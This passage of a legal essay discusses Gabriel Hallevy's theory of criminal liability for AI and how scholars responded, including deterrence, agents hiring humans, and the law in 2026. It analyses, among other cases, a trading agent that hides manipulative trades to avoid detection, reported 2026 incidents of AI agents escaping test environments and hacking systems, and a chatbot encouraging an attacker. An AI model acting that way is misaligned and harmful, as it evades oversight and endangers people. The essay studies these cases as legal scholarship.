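Giannini's summary shows that the 2015 book still includes capital punishment, imprisonment, community service, fines, probation and suspended sentences. Suspended sentences are hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter, because the book has ruled out deterrence for machines and, as the Akron article explains, these sentences work by threatening offenders with prison if they offend again.

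Hallevy says a suspended sentence would work the same way for a machine as for a person, because it exists only in the legal records, provided those records identify the machine precisely. That condition is hard to meet for software, because many machines can run the same program. Suppose 10,000 cars run one program and one of them kills a cyclist. If the court deletes the program from that car, 9,999 copies with the same fault are still on the road. If it deletes every copy, it imposes capital punishment on 9,999 cars that harmed no one. An engineer would fix the program in every car, but that makes sense as a punishment only if the offender is the program, and Hallevy's account of prison as time out of use seems to apply to a single machine.

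Punishing a machine can also burden the people who rely on it. If a court puts a surgical robot out of use for a year, the hospital loses the robot and its patients may wait longer, but the robot loses nothing it is known to value. Hu's list of robot punishments also runs from destruction to fines, and Giannini reports that Hu would take the fines from an insurance fund. That would at least spread the cost.

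### Alternatives to punishing the machine

Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, focus on the faultless programmer. They call an offence a "Hard AI Crime" when a machine has in effect committed it and no identifiable person acted with criminal culpability. In one example, which develops the Random Darknet Shopper, a program that buys necessities for student rooms learns from its users that some people define necessities broadly, and it buys ecstasy in a way its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. The program may also have had hundreds of developers around the world, or no owner.

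They take the idea of punishing such a system more seriously than most critics do. They answer the objection that a machine cannot be culpable by distinguishing legal from moral culpability. Legal culpability, they argue, is about behaviour that shows too little regard for interests the law protects. A company can show too little regard because it has procedures for gathering information, reasoning and making decisions. An AI system has such procedures too, so the law could treat its behaviour in the same way. Punishing it might express society's condemnation and have some deterrent effect, and they conclude that there is a coherent theoretical case for doing so.

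Abbott and Sarch still reject the idea. Punishing AI would require radical legal changes and could have serious drawbacks. People might become confused about what punishment means, or take a conviction as a sign that machines have the same standing as humans. The punishment could also harm innocent people, like the hospital's patients. Once machines had duties under criminal law, they might gradually acquire rights as well. Abbott and Sarch prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability, under which someone has to pay compensation but nobody is convicted of a crime.

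Hallevy can answer these objections only in part. He denies that radical change is necessary, although Lagioia and Sartor's point about legal personhood counts against him. On spillover, he could say that courts already fine companies even though this hurts shareholders who did nothing wrong. But he has no good answer on the alternatives. In the Akron article he mentions the social benefit of making liability harder to escape, but he doesn't weigh it against any drawbacks or ask whether civil law could achieve the same result with fewer drawbacks. The conditional claim in the 2015 preface is compatible with everything Abbott and Sarch recommend.

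Nerantzi and Sartor disagree with Hallevy about deterrence. They argue that sanctions can deter their market-manipulating trading agent, even if nobody can meaningfully blame it, because the agent counts them as costs. They therefore propose a system of deterrence for AI that is separate from criminal law and draws on the economic theory of crime, in which offenders weigh expected gains against expected losses.

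Suppose, for example, that the agent can make $1 million by manipulating a price, the fine is $5 million, and it estimates a 30% chance of being caught. The expected fine is 0.3 × $5 million = $1.5 million, so it would lose $500,000 on average by manipulating the price. An agent built to maximise profit would therefore trade honestly, without feeling fear or remorse.

If this is right, Hallevy gave up on deterrence too soon. The driverless lorry in the previous section illustrates this, since it would have braked if its program had put a higher penalty on killing someone. He could reply that the penalty works only because an engineer put it into the system's calculations beforehand, and that a judge who fines a machine with no such calculation would not change its behaviour. That is fair, but it supports designing machines to respond to sanctions and gives little support to convicting them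 afterwards.

A weakness of the proposal is that an agent that treats penalties purely as costs can gain by avoiding detection as well as by obeying the law. In the example, manipulation is profitable whenever the chance of being caught is below 20%. If the agent could cut that chance to 10% by hiding its trades, the expected fine would be only $500,000, and it would go ahead. Designers could prevent this by having the agent count the full fine whenever it predicts that a trade would be illegal, whatever the chance of being caught, but it would then have to recognise illegal trades reliably.

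A research project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, with a book planned for 2027 or 2028, takes a similar approach. It places AI agents in a new category between persons and things, and proposes building a legal compliance mechanism into their decision-making. Only humans who leave out the mechanism or carelessly delegate tasks to their agents could be punished. Hallevy's scheme already covers those people, along with the careless programmer of the diagnostic system.

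## How lawyers and scholars have received the book, 2015 to 2026

The 2015 monograph seems to have received far fewer reviews than *When Robots Kill*. Two reviewers thought it mattered but disagreed about its quality.

Brad Reid reviewed the book for *Computing Reviews* in April 2015. He called it a "pioneering work" that "carefully and logically moves into legally unknown territory", and predicted that within a few years people would "doubtless" consider it foundational. These quotations come from the book's sales blurb. Publishers select praise for blurbs, and this one cuts parts of the review, so Reid may have had reservations that it omits.

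The American trial lawyer Norm Pattis reviewed the book much more harshly in *AI and the Criminal Law*, on Pattis Blog. He had read the 2013 book and wanted something more systematic. He found "page after page of confusing prose", so bad that he wondered whether an inferior machine-learning program had written it. In one passage, a condition "is neither depended on the offender". Pattis puts much of the blame on Springer, which he thinks did not edit the book. He also says that Hallevy knows the law but lacks a practitioner's feel for it, and that the many footnotes to cases do not clarify the arguments. He still recommends the book, because "there is nowhere else to go".

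Pattis was more interested in when a computer could make its owner guilty of a crime than in whether a prosecutor could charge the computer. In his example, a car's automatic brakes wrongly detect a vehicle ahead and stop the car on a highway. A 15-year-old passenger with no seat belt hits the windscreen. Exposing a minor to a risk of injury is a felony in Connecticut, and some prosecutors would charge the driver over the seat belt alone. It is harder to say whether the driver is also to blame for trusting the brakes, and Pattis finished the book without an answer. Under Hallevy's definition of negligence, a court would at least know to ask whether a reasonable driver could and should have known that the brakes might misfire.

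### Expansionists, moderates and sceptics

Giannini uses the monograph much more fully, and concentrates on it because Hallevy calls it a "full academic generalization" of the subject. Giannini describes Hallevy as the predecessor of almost all discussions of AI and criminal liability, and sorts the scholars who followed into expansionists, moderates and sceptics. These labels draw on earlier ones by Abbott and Sarch and by the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo.

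Expansionists want to radically change the elements of criminal liability, punish AI systems directly, or both. Hallevy is an expansionist only because he would punish AI systems directly; he thinks the elements can stay as they are. Giannini counts Abbott and Sarch, and Lagioia and Sartor, as moderates. The sceptics include Gless, Silverman and Weigend, who argue in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* that today's robots are unsuitable for punishment because they cannot see themselves as morally responsible.

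These groups are a useful guide to the debate, but they sort people by their conclusions and reveal little about their reasons. Lagioia and Sartor are in a different group from Hallevy, although they agree with him about much of the external and fault elements. The expansionists also disagree among themselves. Hallevy thinks retribution is useless for machines, while Christina Mulligan, another of Giannini's expansionists, argues that punishing a robot could give its victims psychological satisfaction even though the robot feels nothing.

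Giannini finds the 2015 book "at times" more moderate than Hallevy's earlier work, which relied heavily on comparing machines with companies. In the book, Hallevy tests machines against each element of a crime, a more careful method that leads him to the same conclusion.

Giannini is more cautious, arguing in the published version of the thesis that AI systems lack criminal agency and that criminal law may be the wrong answer to the harm they do, although direct liability could be useful "to a certain extent". Giannini adds that people might one day expect machines to obey norms, which would be a reason to revisit the question even if the machines had not changed much.

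### Hu's smart robots

Hu accepts that a robot can be a criminal but complains that Hallevy treats the liability of companies as if it nearly settled the matter. As Giannini summarises Hu's argument, only a "smart robot" that meets three conditions should be liable:

- It has algorithms that can make nontrivial moral decisions, meaning choices between actions that ordinary people might consider right or wrong.
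- It can communicate those decisions to humans, including the alternatives it had and the weight it gave to each.
- It has permission to act on its surroundings without immediate human supervision.

Under the first of these, the driverless lorry that ran a man over to arrive on time would arguably not be liable, because it gave no weight to pedestrians and so made no moral decision. A lorry that weighed the man's life against punctuality and chose wrongly might be liable. The awkward result is that a manufacturer could protect its robots from liability by giving them no moral algorithms, though prosecutors could still charge the manufacturer.

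Today's AI agents often work without immediate supervision and can explain their actions fluently, but Hu's communication requirement has little value unless the reasons they give are the ones they acted on.

Hallevy would apply existing offences to machines, but Hu proposes a separate criminal code for robots. Robots can do things that no human can, which may raise moral questions that existing offences don't cover. Hu also thinks society could hold them to a higher standard, for instance by punishing a robot that fails to help someone even where it had no legal duty to act. The code would also let courts convict manufacturers and trainers who failed to stop their robots from breaking it. Giannini asks how convicting them could be fair if robots can misbehave in ways that humans cannot conceive of.

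Hu also expects convicting robots to help investigators find guilty humans, because people who were not at fault would want to cooperate. But those people already have good reason to clear their names, and it isn't obvious why they would need a robot to be on trial before they cooperated.

### A critique from Nigeria

In *A Critique of Gabriel Hallevy's Models of Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam (2022) call his three models of 2010 novel and a good starting point, but insufficient. They imagine a technology company with 2,000 programmers around the world that designs a self-driving car and buys the hardware from a cheap manufacturer with a history of breaking safety rules. The car kills a woman. They object that none of the three models would hold the manufacturer liable, and that tracing each line of code to a particular programmer would be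 a huge task. They add that third parties can modify the software if it is open source. Kim's 2017 New Zealand law thesis had already raised the points about hardware and programmers.

Hallevy's models leave out the manufacturer, but existing law may still cover it. Where the law punishes negligent homicide, a prosecutor needs no theory of AI to charge a firm whose careless work on the brakes killed someone. Someone who modifies open-source code also counts as a programmer under Hallevy's models, though the police may be unable to find them.

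The 2,000 programmers are a more serious problem, because a prosecutor may be unable to prove that any one of them was careless. But this is an objection only to the two models under which humans are liable, and it might even be a reason to favor direct liability.

Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam accept direct liability in principle. They think AI entities could qualify as "active legal actors in criminal justice", provided they have self-awareness, self-consciousness and free will, whereas Hallevy requires much less. They also think legislators would have to review the criminal law before anyone could apply his models, which he denies.

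### Chatbots and AI agents

Authors writing in 2025 and 2026 have been able to study systems that Hallevy mostly had to imagine. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a paper on chatbots, cites his Akron article but looks for intent in the developers. Its example is a hunter who aims at a deer while knowing that the shot will probably hit King William II. The hunter doesn't want to kill the king but could be said to intend it indirectly. Similarly, the designers of the companion app Replika might directly intend to give people an artificial friend and indirectly intend to hold their attention for long periods.

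This reasoning is close to the foreseeability rule that Hallevy applies to machines. It is safer when applied to designers, who undoubtedly have intentions. But it doesn't cover harm they failed to foresee, for which negligence is the more natural charge.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers AI agents that hire people. Agents can already pay humans for physical tasks on a platform called RentAHuman. In February 2026, one agent advertised for somebody to bring a cold Pepsi to its user at the door of a Barcelona club. If the delivery had been a parcel of drugs, the courier might not have known. Such a case reverses Hallevy's model of perpetration-by-another, since the human is the innocent agent and the machine gives the orders.

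Hallevy could call the AI agent the perpetrator if it was aware of what was in the parcel and intended the delivery. Krook rejects this because an AI agent has no legal personhood or guilty mind, and because punishing it seems impractical. Punishment raises the same difficulty here as with the 10,000 cars that run one program, except that the user could replace a punished copy by opening a new chat.

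Krook would rather hold people responsible. Users and the workers they hire through their agents would face strict liability for risks that are common knowledge, and anyone who knowingly bypassed an AI system's safeguards would commit an offence of intent. Without the limit to common knowledge, a court could convict a courier who had no reason to suspect anything. Even with the limit, strict liability may unjustly brand people as wrongdoers, a risk that *Manipulation and the AI Act* mentions.

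For developers, Krook borrows an idea from Australian corporate law called "systems intentionality", which allows a court to infer a company's state of mind from its systems, policies and practices. A company that released an agent with hardly any testing could then be reckless even if no single employee was. This would do much to solve the problem of the 2,000 programmers without requiring a theory of the machine's state of mind.

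Some recent proposals keep a version of direct liability. Krook describes one by Arbel, Salib and Goldstein (2026), which would group a user's agents into an "algorithmic corporation" that can make contracts and spend money. A court could fine the corporation and, if necessary, bankrupt it. This would solve a problem with Hallevy's approach, which is that most AI systems have no money to pay a fine. It would also matter less which copy of an agent had misbehaved. Krook thinks the proposal still has gaps, and that the law must also address the user's own liability.

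Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, reject direct liability but use much the same evidence as Hallevy. They would have courts examine an AI system's goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the standard of care. A court would then map how the system, its developers and its users affected one another, and use the map to divide the blame among the humans and companies involved.

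In the case of the driverless lorry, Hallevy would use the system's forecast of the man's death to presume that it intended to kill him. On Mukherjee and Chang's approach, the same forecast, along with the missing penalty for hitting pedestrians, would be evidence against whoever designed the scoring. This seems the better use of the forecast, because an engineer chose the scores and could have chosen others. Their approach works less well when a system has learned its goals in a way that its developers could not have predicted.

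In their 2025 chapter, Nerantzi and Sartor sort harms from AI into easy, medium and hard cases. They argue that only the hard cases leave a gap in culpability, which they would address through deterrence.

### Which of Hallevy's works people cite

Reid predicted that the 2015 book would become foundational, but that has proved truer of Hallevy's ideas than of the book itself. Several of these authors cite his other works.

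| Work | What it cites from Hallevy | Liability of the machine itself |
|---|---|---|
| Hu | The 2013 book | Adapts it, with conditions |
| Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam | The two 2010 articles | Accepts it in principle, with stricter conditions |
| Giannini | Mainly the 2015 book | Doubtful, but sees some use for it |
| *Manipulation and the AI Act* | The Akron article | Looks to developers instead |
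| Krook | *Virtual Criminal Responsibility*, another early article | Rejects it |
| Mukherjee and Chang | The 2013 book | Rejects it |

One likely reason is that the Akron article is free to download from the university's website and sets out the three models in about 30 pages, while the monograph is long, hard to read and behind a paywall.

Someone who reads only the Akron article will miss the conditional claim in the book's 2015 preface and the book's sorting of cases by grade of fault. They will also read the factory story, which Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam repeat as fact, asking who is liable for "this cold blooded, premeditated murder".

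Mukherjee and Chang cite the 2013 book for the view that robots lack a "culpable mental state". Charney and Pattis found nearly the opposite thesis in it. Hallevy says that a machine used as a mere instrument is innocent, which may be the source of the confusion, but he does not say this of every machine.

### The law in 2026

No jurisdiction appears to have made an AI system criminally liable. Mukherjee and Chang describe AI as property under current law, with no rights or duties. Two American states, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, have ruled out personhood for AI by statute. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would do the same and also declare AI systems nonsentient.

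Official bodies elsewhere have discussed legal personality for AI. The European Parliament once recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the European Union has not created one. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, raised legal personality as a radical option in a July 2025 discussion paper but did not recommend it.

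Hallevy's preface allows for statutes like Idaho's. These statutes don't change the elements of any offence, but they make it very hard to argue that an AI system could commit an offence that applies only to a "person".

Meanwhile, prosecutors have charged the person closest to the system. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, they found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The same year, a Tesla driver in Los Angeles who had been using Autopilot pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter. Mukherjee and Chang warn that people in this position may be blamed regardless of how much control they had.

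Sometimes there is no driver to charge. In October 2023, after a collision, a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath it as it pulled over. Its sensors had detected and tracked the pedestrian, but its software failed to recognise that the person was under the car. Under Hallevy's test, there is a case that the car itself was negligent, since a reasonable driver would have realised what had happened. It is less clear whether the car had the general capability to realise this. California's motor vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's permits, which it could do without deciding what the car was aware of.

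An English court came closer to considering whether a machine could be guilty when it sentenced Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to a royal residence in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. He had told his Replika chatbot, Sarai, that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. Even slight encouragement can make someone an accessory in English law, and Krook thinks a human who had written Sarai's messages would probably have been guilty. The judge accepted that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable.

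In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Hallevy's Akron article describes a security program that did something similar. Under his theory, a court would ask whether the agents were aware that they were entering systems without permission.

Officials directed their response at the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked both how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both, possibly before the end of the month. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever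 is higher, without having to show that a machine had a guilty mind.

Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such tests. If so, the owners of the hacked systems would have to rely on other laws. Hacking offences often require a prosecutor to prove that the accused gained access intentionally, but an agent may break out of a test without anyone at the company intending it or even knowing. If the staff had also taken every reasonable precaution, they would be in the same position as Hallevy's faultless programmer.
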